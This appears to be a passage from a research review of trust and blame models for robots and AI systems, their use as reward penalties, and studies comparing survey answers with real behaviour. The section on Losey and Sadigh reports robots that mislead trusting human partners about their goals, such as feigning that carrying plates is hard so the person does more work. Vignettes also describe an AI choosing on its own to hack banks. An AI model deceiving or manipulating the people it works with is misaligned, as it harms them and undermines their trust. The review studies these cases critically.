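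Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2024), in *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, simulated this adaptive robot and then tested it with 24 students. The simulations predicted that it would keep people's trust on dangerous missions, while a robot with fixed priorities would lose it. The students' average trust was 0.65 for the adaptive robot and 0.42 for a robot that assumed they shared its priorities, but the team's performance score did not differ significantly between the two. The students searched only on dangerous missions, so the experiment did not test a further prediction that differences in priorities would do little harm on safer ones.

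This experiment also provides evidence against the reverse psychology model, although Bhat and colleagues do not discuss it. If people follow advice with a probability equal to their trust and otherwise do the opposite, someone with a trust of 0.42 would follow about 17 of 40 recommendations, but the students followed 28. They could see the threat reading themselves and presumably often reached the same conclusion as the robot they distrusted, which fits the disuse model much better.

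The benefit of adapting to each person also depends on what the robot assumes at the start. The simulated robot began with no information about the person's priorities. *Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) reports that when the robot began with an informed estimate, adapting did not seem to improve trust or performance.

A separate study, in the *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025), directly tested the effect of a wrong human model. Its robot planned for either a cautious or a risk-seeking partner and then worked with a partner of the same or the opposite type. A mismatch significantly lowered the team's reward and the number of tasks completed, both in simulation and with people. The model was wrong about attitudes to risk rather than trust, but the result shows that the harm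 a wrong human model does in simulation can also occur with real partners.

### Misleading a trusting partner

*Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust* (Losey and Sadigh, 2019) uses "trust" differently. In the paper, a trusting person takes a robot's actions as honest evidence of its goals and does not consider that the robot may be choosing those actions to influence the person.

In their main example, a person and a robot set a table over two turns. Both want more plates on the table, but each would rather the other carried them. Carrying is easy for the robot, and if the person knew that, the robot would bring all four plates. Instead, it brings one and stops. The trusting person concludes that carrying must be hard for the robot and fetches two more. The robot's score rises from 2.4 to 2.8, the person's falls from 4 to 2, and the table has three plates instead of four. The deception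 fails if the person is fairly sure that carrying is easy for the robot and knows that the robot might mislead them.

Manipulation can sometimes help the person. In another simulation, a person and a robot pushed a table towards a goal. The robot first pulled it the wrong way, which convinced the person that the robot had little interest in the goal and led them to take over. Both had lower costs than when the robot planned with either of two simpler models of the person. But when the simulated person did not learn from the robot's actions, the pulling was wasted effort, and the manipulative robot could do worse than the others.

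Losey and Sadigh also ran an experiment in which ten people used a keyboard to balance a simulated pole on a cart with a robot's help. One version of the robot always helped, while the other unbalanced the pole at the start to get the person more involved. People did more of the work with the second robot, and the pole stayed upright for less time. They also came to doubt that this robot's goal was to keep the pole upright, although it was. Their agreement with statements that it had this goal averaged 3.45 out of 7, compared with 5.60 for the robot that always helped. However, they felt they understood both robots about equally well.

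The experiment shows that a robot can mislead people about its goals in this way. But it does not test how well the model predicts people's responses, because Losey and Sadigh wrote the unbalancing rule by hand, drawing on their model, instead of computing it with the planner.

### Coefficients that nobody measured

*Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (2026) reports that, of all its simulated scenarios, the one with an unreliable robot produced the highest trust and the worst performance. This could mean that people will trust bad robots or that the trust formula is flawed, and more runs of the same simulation cannot determine which.

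Balepur, Pei and Sundaram (2025), in *Do You Trust the Process?*, give a formula simple enough to check by hand. They simulate an aid organisation that distributes a resource, such as cooking stoves, among 15 households over 25 rounds. Each household accepts what it is offered with a probability equal to its trust in the organisation. Trust then changes as follows:

new trust = 0.5 × old trust + 0.5 × (0.8 × own benefit + 0.2 × fairness)

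Fairness is 1 minus the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality, calculated for the household and its neighbours. Earlier research guided the choice of factors, but Balepur and colleagues chose the coefficients themselves rather than fitting them to data, and they tested no people.

Balepur and colleagues compared three learning agents. One had no information about trust, one knew each household's initial trust, and one estimated trust from which offers the households accepted. The agents' reward balanced serving households against saving resources and did not include trust itself. When these aims had equal weight and initial trust was low, knowing households' trust helped the organisation by its own measure but made the distribution less fair and lowered trust. Balepur and colleagues suspect that the agent with this knowledge stopped offering resources to distrustful households.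 The agent that estimated trust was usually fairer and preserved more trust than the agent with no information, but its results were somewhat worse for the organisation.

The level of trust that could be sustained depended heavily on the chosen coefficients. The organisation's whole budget is 1, so an equal split gives each household a benefit of about 0.07. Even if every household accepts its share and fairness is perfect, trust settles at 0.8 × 0.07 + 0.2 × 1, or about 0.25, whatever its starting value. A community that began with a trust of 0.8 would lose most of it, even though the organisation had divided its whole budget equally. With the weights on benefit and fairness swapped, trust would settle at about 0.81.

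## Blame models and their use as penalties

Trust builds up over many experiences, but people usually blame an agent for a single event. A running total of successes and failures therefore cannot predict blame. A blame model needs information about what the agent did, what it knew at the time and what it could have done instead. To use the model as a penalty, designers have to supply that information for every action the agent might take.

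### What blame depends on

In Malle's path model, people first ask whether an agent caused a harm, then whether it meant to. If the harm was intentional, blame depends on the agent's reasons. If it was accidental, blame depends on whether the agent had a duty to prevent it and was able to. An owner may blame a robot that broke a plate by carrying it too fast, but would hardly blame one that dropped it because a running child knocked its arm. In *Lucky or clever?* (2018), Gerstenberg, Ullman and colleagues point out that the path model makes no quantitative predictions. A designer therefore cannot subtract its output from a reward.

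Stuart and Kneer (2021), in *Guilty Artificial Minds*, gave each of 513 people one of twelve versions of a vignette in which "Jarvis" spreads a fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. Jarvis was a human employee, a company or a robot, and either knew about the pollution or did not. In half of the versions, a dry season made many people ill. In the others, heavy rain diluted the fertiliser and nobody was harmed. Participants rated how much blame Jarvis deserved, from 1 to 7.

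Knowledge had the largest effect on blame, explaining 22% of the variation that the other factors left over, compared with 4% for the type of agent. Whether anyone fell ill had no significant effect overall, but it did affect blame for the robot. When people fell ill, participants blamed the robot less than the human or the company, and less than they blamed it when nobody fell ill. Stuart and Kneer suspect that after a real harm people look for a human to hold responsible. They warn that a robot learning from such feedback could come to prefer actions with a higher risk of harm.

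The evidence for that warning is weak. The difference between the robot that did harm and the one that got lucky was barely significant when the robot knew about the pollution (p = 0.047) and not significant when it did not (p = 0.078), and all the data come from one story. The finding that people blame a harmful robot less than a harmful human is better supported. But a blame model fitted to these ratings would reproduce both patterns, whether or not they are real.

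*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, by Carro and Lagnado, looked at how blame depends on who decides what. The first section described two of its stories, in which someone hacks banks to make money. Here are the average blame ratings from 0 to 100, with between about 50 and 90 people in each row:

| What happens | Blame for the AI system | Blame for the human |
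|---|---|---|
| Human tells AI to hack banks, and it does | 47 | 87 |
| Human tells AI to make money, and it decides to hack banks | 74 | 50 |
| AI decides by itself to seek money, and hacks banks | 73 | 49 |
| AI tells human to hack banks, and the human does | 57 | 87 |
| AI tells human to make money, and the human decides to hack banks | 26 | 94 |

People excused the AI system for following orders, but not the human. Carro and Lagnado think this is because people see an AI system as less free to refuse. But once the AI system had chosen the method, it made no difference to how much people blamed it whether it had also chosen the goal, even though in the version where it chose the goal, it wanted the money to gain power.

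The ratings also depended on who else was in the story. In another study, Carro and Lagnado added the AI system's developer, who had discovered in testing that the system could attack banks and released it anyway. The developer received about 78 points of blame. In a third, they described the system as two parts, a language model that planned the hack and a tool that carried it out. Blame for the user who had asked only for money fell from 50 to 28, although the user had done the same thing. So a designer who turns such ratings into a penalty also has to decide whom the story mentions.

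It is unclear whether people generally blame machines more or less than humans. Carro and Lagnado cite studies that found people blamed the machine more in driving and about equally in healthcare, while Stuart and Kneer found people blamed it less in farming. A blame model fitted in one of these settings could be wrong in another about whether people blame the machine or the human more.

### Blame for poor decisions

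Gerstenberg and colleagues turned part of this psychology into a formula. It combines how much an action changes people's expectations of the agent with how much the action mattered to the outcome.

In one example, a goalkeeper faces a striker who shoots to the right 80% of the time. The model has three types of goalkeeper. An average one relies on the striker's habits, a skilled one can sense where this shot will go, and an unskilled one also has a hunch about this shot but is usually wrong. With some random error in every choice, the average goalkeeper saves 58% of shots, the skilled one 81% and the unskilled one 19%. If the three types are equally common, an observer expects a new goalkeeper to save 53%.

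Suppose the goalkeeper dives left and the ball goes right. In this situation, an unskilled goalkeeper would dive left 82% of the time, an average one 29% and a skilled one 18%. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the goalkeeper is unskilled rises from 33% to 63%, and the expected share of future saves falls to 37%. If the goalkeeper instead dives right and the ball goes left, the expected share falls only to 42%, because an average goalkeeper would usually have made the same choice. The model therefore predicts more blame for the dive to the left.

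The other part of the formula is called pivotality:

pivotality = 1 / (*N* + 1)

*N* is the smallest number of other things that would have had to be different for the action to decide the outcome. The goalkeeper would have saved the ball by diving the other way, so *N* is 0 and pivotality is 1. If a gardener's flower dies and the only other fertiliser would have failed too, *N* is 1 and pivotality is 0.5. The prediction is a weighted sum:

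responsibility = α + *w*₁ × change in expectation + *w*₂ × pivotality

Gerstenberg and colleagues put the change in expectation and pivotality on a common scale, and both weights came out at 28. They tested the model on ratings from 82 people who judged either goalkeepers or game-show contestants guessing where a spinner would land, and from 41 people who judged gardeners. The model's predictions correlated at 0.86 with average ratings held out from the fitting, with a typical error of about 11 points out of 100. The correlation was 0.70 when the model used only the change in expectation and 0.63 when it used only pivotality.

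This is a good fit, but to only 24 average ratings. The model also relied on participants' judgments of how likely each agent was to be skilled, average or unskilled, which Gerstenberg and colleagues used to work out what people had expected beforehand. A designer who wanted predictions for a new chore would have to collect such judgments again or guess them. The model covers only failures of skill by human agents who meant no harm.

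A blame model used as a penalty could also make a robot too conventional. The penalty is larger when an unusual choice fails than when a usual one does, so the robot might do what everyone expects even when it has good private information that favors something else.

### Simulating what would have happened

One agent's effect on the outcome is harder to determine in a team. In *Towards a computational model of responsibility judgments in sequential human-AI collaboration*, Tsirtsis, Gomez-Rodriguez and Gerstenberg studied a human and an AI system who share a car and try to reach the human's workplace on time. The human knows which roads are closed, the AI system knows where traffic is heavy, and neither knows about accidents. During the trip, the AI system asks who should drive the rest of the way, and the human decides.

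The human's predicted responsibility for arriving late is:

responsibility = α₁ + α₂ × *E* + α₃ × *S* + α₄ × *E* × *S*

*E* is the probability that a sensible person would have made the opposite decision, given what the human knew. *S* is the probability that the opposite decision would have got the car there on time. The researchers estimated *S* by simulating the rest of the trip many times.

Fifty people rated 16 failed trips. The model's predictions correlated at 0.83 with their average ratings of the human's responsibility, compared with 0.38 for a simple count of the steps the human drove. A version with *E* alone predicted nearly as well as the full model, and a version with *S* alone did worst of the six versions compared. The trips came in pairs that looked identical, but in one trip of each pair the opposite decision would have succeeded. In those trips, ratings of the human's responsibility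 were only 6.5 points out of 100 higher, with a 95% interval from −0.75 to 13.8. People seem to have judged mainly whether the decision looked sensible at the time.

For the AI system, the results were reversed. The team's model, which used the chance of success without any AI help plus a share of whatever responsibility the human did not receive, correlated with the ratings at 0.64. The number of steps the AI system drove correlated at 0.96. That figure is less impressive than it looks, because the AI system's average ratings differed little between trips, but the step count also had less than half the model's error.

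To penalise the AI system, a designer needs the model of its responsibility, and the best one available only counts how long the system drove. Such a penalty would encourage the system to leave the driving to the human, even when it had the better route. The trust-maximising robot in Chen and colleagues' simulations similarly tended to leave the wine glass to its partner.

Averages also hide a lot of disagreement. Tsirtsis and colleagues checked which of their six models best predicted each person's ratings of the human. The full model was best for the group but for only 3 of the 50 people, while the step count was best for 21. A penalty based on average ratings may therefore suit few individual owners.

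A newer model, from Wu, Sridhar and Gerstenberg's *Helping and hindering as counterfactual difference-making*, adds intention. In their experiments, a red figure tries to reach a star on a grid before time runs out, and a blue figure can move boxes into or out of red's way. The model infers from blue's moves whether blue meant to help or hinder. It then simulates whether red would have reached the star without blue, to measure the difference blue made. In the first experiment, a weighted sum of intention and difference made had a correlation of 0.93 with people's ratings of blue's responsibility, compared with 0.90 for intention alone.

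For that result, the researchers used other participants' answers about blue's intention and about what would have happened without blue. But the program's own estimates, computed from the scene, correlated with those answers at 0.93 and 0.97. This model is therefore the easiest of the three to turn into a penalty, at least on a grid where the program knows all the rules.

Another experiment shows a pattern that a penalty should probably not copy. Some participants saw two figures meet twice, and others saw only the second meeting, in which red always failed. Those who saw both meetings rated red's responsibility for the second failure at 73 points, compared with 44 among those who saw only the second. They rated blue's responsibility at 50, compared with 60. The shift was larger when blue had hindered red both times. Wu and colleagues connect this with victim blaming. A robot with a penalty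 based on these ratings would be penalized less for getting in someone's way if that person should have expected it.

### Responsibility by definition

The models above predict people's answers, so new ratings can prove them wrong. Logicians and computer scientists instead define formal responsibility mathematically, so an agent's share of responsibility follows from the rules of the situation, regardless of what anyone thinks of the agent.

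Mu and Najib (2026), in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, give the example of two self-driving cars approaching a snowy junction. If they brake, car 1 fails to stop with probability 0.2 and car 2 with probability 0.6. They crash if neither stops. Suppose neither car brakes, so that a crash is certain. To divide the responsibility, Mu and Najib calculate how likely the crash would have been if one or both cars had done their best to avoid it:

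| Who brakes | Probability of a crash |
|---|---|
| Neither car | 1 |
| Only car 2 | 0.6 |
| Only car 1 | 0.2 |
| Both cars | 0.12 |

Car 1's failure to brake adds 0.48 to the probability of a crash if car 2 brakes, and 0.8 if it does not. The average, 0.64, is car 1's responsibility. The same calculation gives car 2 a responsibility of 0.24. These averages are called Shapley values, which game theorists use to divide a joint result fairly among those who produced it. Car 1 gets the larger share because its better brakes gave it more power to prevent the crash. The shares add up to 0.88, and the remaining 0.12 is the probability of a crash even if both cars brake.

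Mu and Najib also show how to use this number in planning. They give each agent a payoff that combines its ordinary reward with its responsibility, then compute a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no agent can gain by changing only its own strategy. In the junction example, if car 2 does not brake, car 1 can reduce its responsibility from 0.64 to zero by braking. If the payoff subtracted 10 points per unit of responsibility, this reduction would be worth up to 6.4 points of lost travel time, in addition to whatever avoiding the crash itself is worth.

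Under this definition, a car that brakes bears no responsibility even if it skids into the other car. Mu and Najib say they are not formalising moral responsibility, and they do not try to determine whether people would excuse the braking car.

A definition can also take excuses into account. Hammond and Belle (2018), in *Deep Tractable Probabilistic Models for Moral Responsibility*, use one by Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner:

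blameworthiness = increase in the probability of the bad outcome × (*N* − extra cost of the alternative) / *N*

Suppose a robot carries all the plates in one trip, which raises the probability of a breakage by 0.5 compared with making two trips, and the second trip has a cost of 0.2. With *N* = 1, the blameworthiness of making one trip is 0.5 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.4. With *N* = 10 it is 0.49, because the cost reduces blame less when *N* is larger. If there are several alternatives, blameworthiness is calculated against each one and the highest value is used.

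Hammond and Belle used human data, but not to fit a model of blame. Their program learned probabilities and values from records of decisions, including a survey on trolley problems, in which people choose whom to save from a runaway train. Respondents said what they would do themselves, not whom they would blame. The researchers checked that blameworthiness was zero where it clearly should be and higher in worse cases. They admit that anything more exact would probably require an extensive survey of human opinion.

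### From judgments to rewards

In *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?* (2021), Dan Hendrycks and colleagues gave game-playing agents what they called an artificial conscience. The agents learned to play 25 text adventure games, which often reward theft or violence. A language model trained on human judgments of short written scenarios checked each action an agent was considering. If the model classified the action as wrong, the agent subtracted a fixed amount from the action's estimated value. These agents behaved less immorally than agents without the penalty and made about as much progress in the games.

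The team measured immoral behaviour with human labels for events in the games, not with the language model that imposed the penalty, so an agent that merely exploited the language model's errors would not have scored well. But the model predicted wrongness, not blame. It had no separate inputs for what the agent knew or could have prevented, which matter greatly when judging blame for accidents.

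Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, used human ratings directly as rewards. They collected morality ratings for 50 actions, such as picking up illegal items at the post office. A bandit algorithm then made 1,000 choices among 25 of these actions, and its reward each time was the human rating of the chosen action plus a little random noise. Afterwards it had to choose among the other 25 actions without further feedback.

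The algorithm had to guess how people had rated actions it had never tried. It used a language model's table of how similar each pair of actions was. If stealing candy had earned a low reward, the algorithm expected a low reward for similar actions. Wynn and colleagues repeated this with tables from many language models. When a table was closer to people's judgments of similarity, the algorithm chose actions with higher ratings and made fewer choices rated below 50 on the 100-point scale. This held for both the familiar and the new actions.

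The algorithm's guesses for the new actions amount to a small fitted model of moral judgment, and the researchers could compare its choices with real ratings. But each action had one fixed rating, regardless of what the agent knew or what happened next. Jarvis does the same thing in all twelve versions of Stuart and Kneer's story, so Wynn and colleagues' reward would be the same for all of them.

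Nobandegani and colleagues trained bargaining agents with punishment instead of ratings. The agents learn by making offers to a cognitive model, a program that imitates the steps of a person's decision. The model compares each offer with an expected amount, gives extra weight to losses, and refuses if the offer falls short. Simulating a bad mood increases the weight on losses. The reward includes no term for fairness or blame, but refusals can make low offers earn the agent less than higher ones.

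The agent's fairness therefore depends on how often the simulated partner refuses. An agent that offers half keeps 50% of the money, and one that offers 40% keeps 60%. An agent that values every dollar equally does better by offering half only if the partner accepts the 40% offer less than five-sixths as often as the even split. Nobandegani and colleagues cite experiments in which people almost always accepted half and often refused less than 30%. If real people are a little more willing than the simulated partner to accept 40%, an agent trained on them would learn to offer less than half.

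None of these projects fitted a model to blame ratings, trained an agent against it and then asked people how much they blamed the agent. Gerstenberg, Tsirtsis, Wu and their colleagues built models that predict ratings of blame or responsibility, but did not use them to train anything. The agents that learned from moral judgments used ratings of right and wrong or simulated refusals, and Mu and Najib's agents plan with a formal definition. Jiminy Cricket comes closest, because its penalty came from a model of human judgments and its evaluation used labels that people had written separately. But those people labelled the games in advance and did not judge what the trained agents did.

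## Whether answers to vignettes predict behaviour

Most of the ratings behind blame models, and many of those behind trust models, come from people with nothing at stake. To test how well such answers match behaviour, political scientists and sociologists have compared people's answers about an imaginary choice with what people did when the choice was real.

A survey can be wrong about levels, relative effects, or both. Suppose 30% of owners say they would switch off a robot that broke a plate, and 10% say they would switch off one that was merely slow. Those percentages are levels, and the 20-point difference between them is the relative effect of breaking a plate. If 50% and 30% would actually do so, the survey is wrong about the levels but right about the relative effect.

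### Votes on real and imaginary immigrants

Until 2003, voters in some Swiss municipalities decided by secret ballot whether individual immigrants should become citizens. Before each vote, they received a leaflet giving the applicant's age, sex, origin, education, language skills and a few other facts. In *Validating vignette and conjoint survey experiments against real-world behavior*, Hainmueller, Hangartner and Yamamoto (2015) surveyed 1,979 Swiss citizens from these municipalities, who accepted or rejected imaginary applicants described with the same kinds of facts.

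In the real votes, country of origin mattered most. Applicants from Turkey and the former Yugoslavia were 15 to 19 percentage points more likely to be rejected than similar applicants from the Netherlands. Most other characteristics made little difference.

Each respondent saw one of five survey formats. A separate group of university students and staff also saw one of the five. The errors below are the differences, in percentage points, between the survey and the votes across 21 effects. The correlation is between the survey's predictions and the share of votes against each real applicant. A model fitted directly to the votes has a correlation of 0.58.

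| Survey format | Average error | Largest error | Correlation with votes | Respondents who accepted everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two applicants, in a table | 2 | 9 | 0.44 | 56% |
| Two applicants, in paragraphs | 3 | 15 | 0.29 | 63% |
| One applicant, in a table | 5 | 19 | 0.29 | 70% |
| One applicant, in a paragraph | 4 | 17 | 0.26 | 72% |
| Two in a table, must pick one | 4 | 21 | 0.34 | not applicable |
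| Two in a table, must pick one (university group) | 7 | 28 | 0.13 | not applicable |

The best format reproduced the penalty for Turkish and Yugoslav applicants almost exactly, even though the survey took place more than ten years after the last vote and respondents had an obvious reason to hide prejudice.

The average errors make the other formats look better than they were, because most of the 21 true effects were close to zero. A format could miss the one that mattered and still have a small average error. People who read a paragraph about one applicant at a time, the format most like the real leaflets, showed no clear penalty for any origin, yet the average error was only 4 points.

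Hainmueller and colleagues think that comparing two applicants made people try harder. Fewer people accepted every applicant in the paired formats, and someone who accepts everyone shows no effect of origin or anything else. People also spent about 60% more time on the paired tasks. But they had twice as many applicants to judge, so they spent less time on each and had more chances to reject at least one. The paired format has a clear advantage, but it is less clear that extra effort explains it.

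Blame researchers often use a format close to the weakest one. Stuart and Kneer, for example, gave each participant a single story about Jarvis. Recruitment is also a concern, since the university group did not penalise Turkish or Yugoslav applicants but penalised Germans by 10 points, whereas the voters had barely penalised Germans.

Even the best format had the level wrong. It predicted that voters would reject 21% of the real applicants, and they rejected 37%.

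### Employers, emails and land disputes

Later tests have been less encouraging. For *Factorial Survey Experiments to Predict Real-World Behavior*, Forster and Neugebauer (2024) sent 3,002 fictitious apprenticeship applications to German employers. Eight weeks later they invited the same employers to a survey about nearly identical applicants, and 480 completed it.

A Turkish name lowered an applicant's chance of an invitation by 7 percentage points in reality but made no difference in the survey. Starting a degree and dropping out lowered an applicant's chances by 5 points in the survey. In reality, applicants who had dropped out did 2.8 points better than those who had never started a degree, but the difference was not statistically significant.

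Forster and Neugebauer checked whether answers were more trustworthy among employers who were less inclined to give socially approved answers, who took longer, or who said they took surveys seriously. None of these groups showed the real penalty for a Turkish name. The lack of a side-by-side comparison doesn't easily explain the failure either, because employers saw all eight applicants on one page before making their final choices.

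The overall invitation rates were close, at 59% in the survey and 54% in reality. This may be a coincidence, since the survey included applicants with weaker school certificates and varied their grades. Even so, the survey got the overall rate about right but the effects wrong, which is the reverse of the Swiss result.

Petzold and Wolbring (2019), in *What Can We Learn From Factorial Surveys About Human Behavior?*, studied a decision that required less effort. They sent 140 students an obviously misdirected email awarding a scholarship to somebody else. Another 140 students saw a picture of the email and rated how likely they would be to point out the mistake. In the survey, 66.5% chose "definitely", the highest rating. Of the students who were sent the real email, 37.9% replied. Spam filters may account for some of the difference.

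In both groups, students were more helpful when the scholarship was large, and it made no clear difference whether the intended recipient had a German or an Arabic name. But the larger scholarship raised the real reply rate by 20 percentage points, and the survey rating by only 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 10. Petzold and Wolbring had too few participants to tell whether the effects differed in size. If they did, one likely reason is that the average rating was already 8.9, which left little room for a larger scholarship to raise it. Ratings that overstate how helpful people are can therefore make an effect look smaller than it is.

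In *Validating Vignette Designs with Real-world Data*, Whiting and Ma (2020) surveyed 1,897 rural residents of China about disputes over land. People who imagined a dispute were more likely to say they would take legal action than people with real disputes were to have taken it. The gap was largest for the more demanding steps, petitioning the government and going to court. The estimated effects of political connections and legal knowledge on what people do also differed significantly between imagined and real disputes.

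Petzold and Wolbring suggest that surveys mislead most when the approved answer is easy to give and hard to live up to. This fits the results on land disputes and Turkish names, but not those on university dropouts, since employers have no reason to be ashamed of preferring one school record to another. How hard an answer is to act on is probably still a useful guide to how far to trust it. Owners can switch off a robot easily and without embarrassment, so their answers about doing that deserve more confidence than their answers about suing its maker.

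### Mice, people and electric shocks

Moral choices might be especially hard to predict, because few people have practised making them. *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys* (Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets, 2018) tested students on a real version of the trolley problem. Each student entered a room with two cages connected to a shock machine. After 20 seconds, five mice in one cage would get a painful shock, unless the student pressed a button to send it to a single mouse in the other. The machine delivered no shocks, but the students learned this only afterwards.

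Of the 192 students who faced the cages, 16% refused to shock the single mouse. Of 83 others who read a description, 34% said they would refuse. The hypothetical answers therefore overstated the refusal rate. Perhaps surprisingly, people were more willing to harm the one mouse when they thought the harm was real.

Both groups had also rated, from 1 to 5, how appropriate it was to sacrifice one to save several in ten imaginary dilemmas. In the group that only read about the mice, each extra point multiplied the odds of choosing to press the button by 2.14, which would move a typical student from a 66% chance of pressing to about 81%. In the group that faced the cages, each extra point multiplied the odds by 1.35, which would move a student from 84% to about 88%, and the effect was not statistically significant (p = 0.406). Bostyn and colleagues concluded that research on hypothetical dilemmas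 does little to predict actual behaviour.

Several psychologists published objections. The most serious came from Evans and Brandt, and is described in Bostyn and Roets's reply, *Should Trolleys Be Scared of Mice?* (2019). Evans and Brandt pointed out that a significant result in one group and an insignificant one in another do not show that the groups differ. When they tested the difference directly, it was not significant. Bostyn and Roets replied that this test had less than a 50% chance of detecting even a medium-sized difference. They conceded that their study was "far from conclusive" on the point, but maintained that the group facing real mice was large enough to show a link if there was one.

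That defence is too generous. The published test statistic implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.7 to 2.7 for the real-life odds ratio, so the data are compatible both with no link and with a link as strong as the one in the imaginary version.

The experiment also never asked the students in the laboratory whether pressing the button was morally right. The ten dilemmas measured moral judgements, while the mouse experiment recorded an action, and people sometimes do what they think is wrong. But the students who only read about the mice also said what they would do, not what was right, so this mismatch alone cannot explain why the ratings seemed to predict their answers better. Another weakness is that the students who faced the cages were, on average, 55% sure that no shock would come, although leaving out the most sceptical did not change the results.

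The ratings did predict how students felt about their real choice. Those who were more willing to sacrifice one to save several in the imaginary dilemmas had fewer doubts about their decision and felt less uncomfortable.

Bostyn and colleagues have since run a larger experiment, *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys* (2025), with 794 participants and real shocks to people. Participants first answered traditional dilemmas, then faced a real one two weeks later. Two volunteers were about to receive a painful but safe shock, and the participant could redirect it to a third by walking up to that person and pressing a button on their shoulder, as Bostyn explains in *What a real-life ‘trolley problem’ reveals about morality*.

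This time the hypothetical answers did predict the real choices, "moderately" according to the paper's abstract, though Bostyn calls the connection "only very modest" in an essay. The mouse study had led to the conclusion that such answers have almost no predictive value, and the newer result supports a weaker conclusion, that their predictive value is limited.

After watching the first shocks, participants faced the same choice again. About a third switched, mostly to share out the pain. Bostyn reports that the first decision did not predict the second. This is plausible, because if one option drew four in five people in each round and the two decisions were unrelated, about a third would switch. People took into account what had already happened, which a vignette about a single event leaves out. An owner's response to a second broken plate may likewise depend on the first.

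*Consequential Ethical Dilemmas* (Dickinson, 2026) found that people's answers to hypothetical trolley problems were linked to their choices about real money four or five years later. Dickinson asked 301 people who had answered the trolley problems to decide which of several strangers would lose a $1 bonus. Those who had always minimised deaths were more likely to minimise lost bonuses (one-tailed p = 0.003). Those who had stood by when acting would have saved more people were more likely to do so again (p = 0.035). Evidence of a link was weaker for actively causing needless harm (p = 0.072).

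However, some of the factors associated with these choices changed. People who scored higher on a test of reflective thinking were less likely to be consistent minimisers when the choices involved imaginary lives, but more likely when they involved real dollars. This experiment cannot establish whether the reversal came from the real stakes or from the switch from lives to dollars. Either way, a model that used reflective thinking to predict the hypothetical choices would have got the direction of the association wrong for the real ones.

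### What a blame rating should predict

These experiments compare what people say they would do with what they actually do. A blame rating is a judgement of someone else's conduct, so the results apply to it only indirectly. In a commentary on the mouse experiment, Białek, Turpin and Fugelsang (2019) argue that hypothetical dilemmas are well suited to studying how people judge others, because nearly everyone judges people who make such choices, though few ever have to make one.

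A rating may be enough for a designer who only wants to know what strangers would think of a robot. But a penalty in a reward trades blame against task points, so it should reflect some loss that blame leads to. People who blame an agent may punish it, demand damages or stop cooperating with it, and they may do one of these without the others. An owner cannot fine a robot, but may claim money from its maker. Another owner may hardly blame the robot and still return it because it keeps breaking plates.

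The mock-jury experiment in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* compares blame with damages. Each of the 199 American participants read two of four stories in which a generative AI system contributed to an accidental harm, such as the loss of a company's data. They divided the fault among the victim, the user, the company that deployed the system and, at first, the system itself.

Participants also answered yes-or-no questions about how the factors in Malle's path model applied to each person or company. When the answers implied that one party deserved more blame than another, that party received at least as much fault in 84% of comparisons, compared with 58% if the fault shares were shuffled at random. When the answers implied equal blame, the two shares were within 10 percentage points of each other in only 37% of comparisons, compared with 27% by chance. So the factors predict which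 party gets more fault much better than they predict how much fault each party gets.

About 36% of participants gave the AI system some of the fault. The researchers then told everyone that the law does not allow this and asked them to divide the fault again. In 73% of the answers that had blamed the system, the deploying company did not take over all of the system's share, and some went to the victim or the user. Much of this came from participants scaling up the remaining shares in proportion, but in 27% of the answers the victim or user received more than proportional scaling would have given them. A model that correctly predicts blame for a machine may therefore be a poor guide to who pays for what the machine did.

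The amount they pay also depends on the law. Suppose the harm is worth $100,000, and a juror puts 19% of the fault on the victim, 1% on the company and 80% on the user. If each party pays only for its own share, the company owes $1,000. Under a rule called joint and several liability, the victim can collect the full $81,000 from the company. At 0% fault, the company would owe nothing under either rule, so a single percentage point can change what it owes by as much as $81,000.

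In the last stage, participants saw a calculator that turned their fault percentages into payments. Most did not adjust their answers to change who got paid. Among those who learned of a rule where payment jumps at a threshold, 10 of 258 answers crossed the threshold, compared with 3 of 131 in the control group. None of the four rules had a significant effect alone, but together they raised the share of answers on the side that favoured the victim by 3.9 percentage points (95% interval 0.3 to 7.6).

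Nobody in this experiment paid or received damages, so it is still a vignette study, and real juries may be more sensitive to the money. The researchers cite work by Eli Best and John Donohue on American states where victims who bear most of the fault get nothing. Juries there were less likely to assign victims more than half of the fault than juries in states without that rule. Different kinds of cases may reach trial in the two groups of states, so this difference doesn't prove that juries bend the facts. But it is a reason not to assume that fault ratings stay the same once they have consequences.

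The experiment also does not show how much money people would choose to take from someone they blame, because a legal formula set the payments. Fitting the model to sanctions, such as refusals in bargaining games like those of Nobandegani and colleagues, is more direct than fitting it to ratings. Refusals measure the withdrawal of cooperation, but not whether the person also felt blame.

### The right order and the wrong trade-off

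A model that ranks actions correctly can still lead a robot to make bad decisions. Suppose the robot loses 20 task points whenever its owner switches it off for the day, and earns 5 more points for carrying the dishes quickly than for carrying them carefully. In a survey, 40% of owners say they would switch off a robot that carried dishes quickly, and 10% say they would switch off one that carried them carefully. If the survey answers are accurate, carrying the dishes carefully avoids an expected loss of 0.3 × 20 = 6 points, which is more than the 5 points gained by speed, so the robot carries them carefully.

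Now suppose real owners switch the robot off half as often as they say they would, 20% of the time for quick carrying and 5% for careful. By carrying carefully, the robot then gives up 5 points to save only 3, even though the survey answers had the right order and ratio for the two rates.

An error that adds the same amount to every prediction does less damage. If the real figures were 50% and 20%, the difference would still be 30 percentage points and the robot would make the same choice. This matters for the Swiss survey, where the level was off by 16 points but most effects in the best format were close.

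Even a constant error biases the robot's choices when one option carries no predicted penalty. For instance, the designer might treat asking the owner to carry the dishes as free of blame. If the model overstates the chance of being switched off by 10 percentage points for every job the robot attempts, each attempt carries an excess penalty of 2 task points, so the robot will ask for help too often.

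A designer who knows how much people exaggerate can lower the weight on the penalty to compensate. Measuring the exaggeration requires some observations of real behaviour, though perhaps far fewer than training the robot on real people would. A single weight is enough only if people exaggerate all responses equally. The land disputes suggest that people overstate difficult responses more than easy ones, so a penalty covering complaints, returns and lawsuits would need a separate correction for each.

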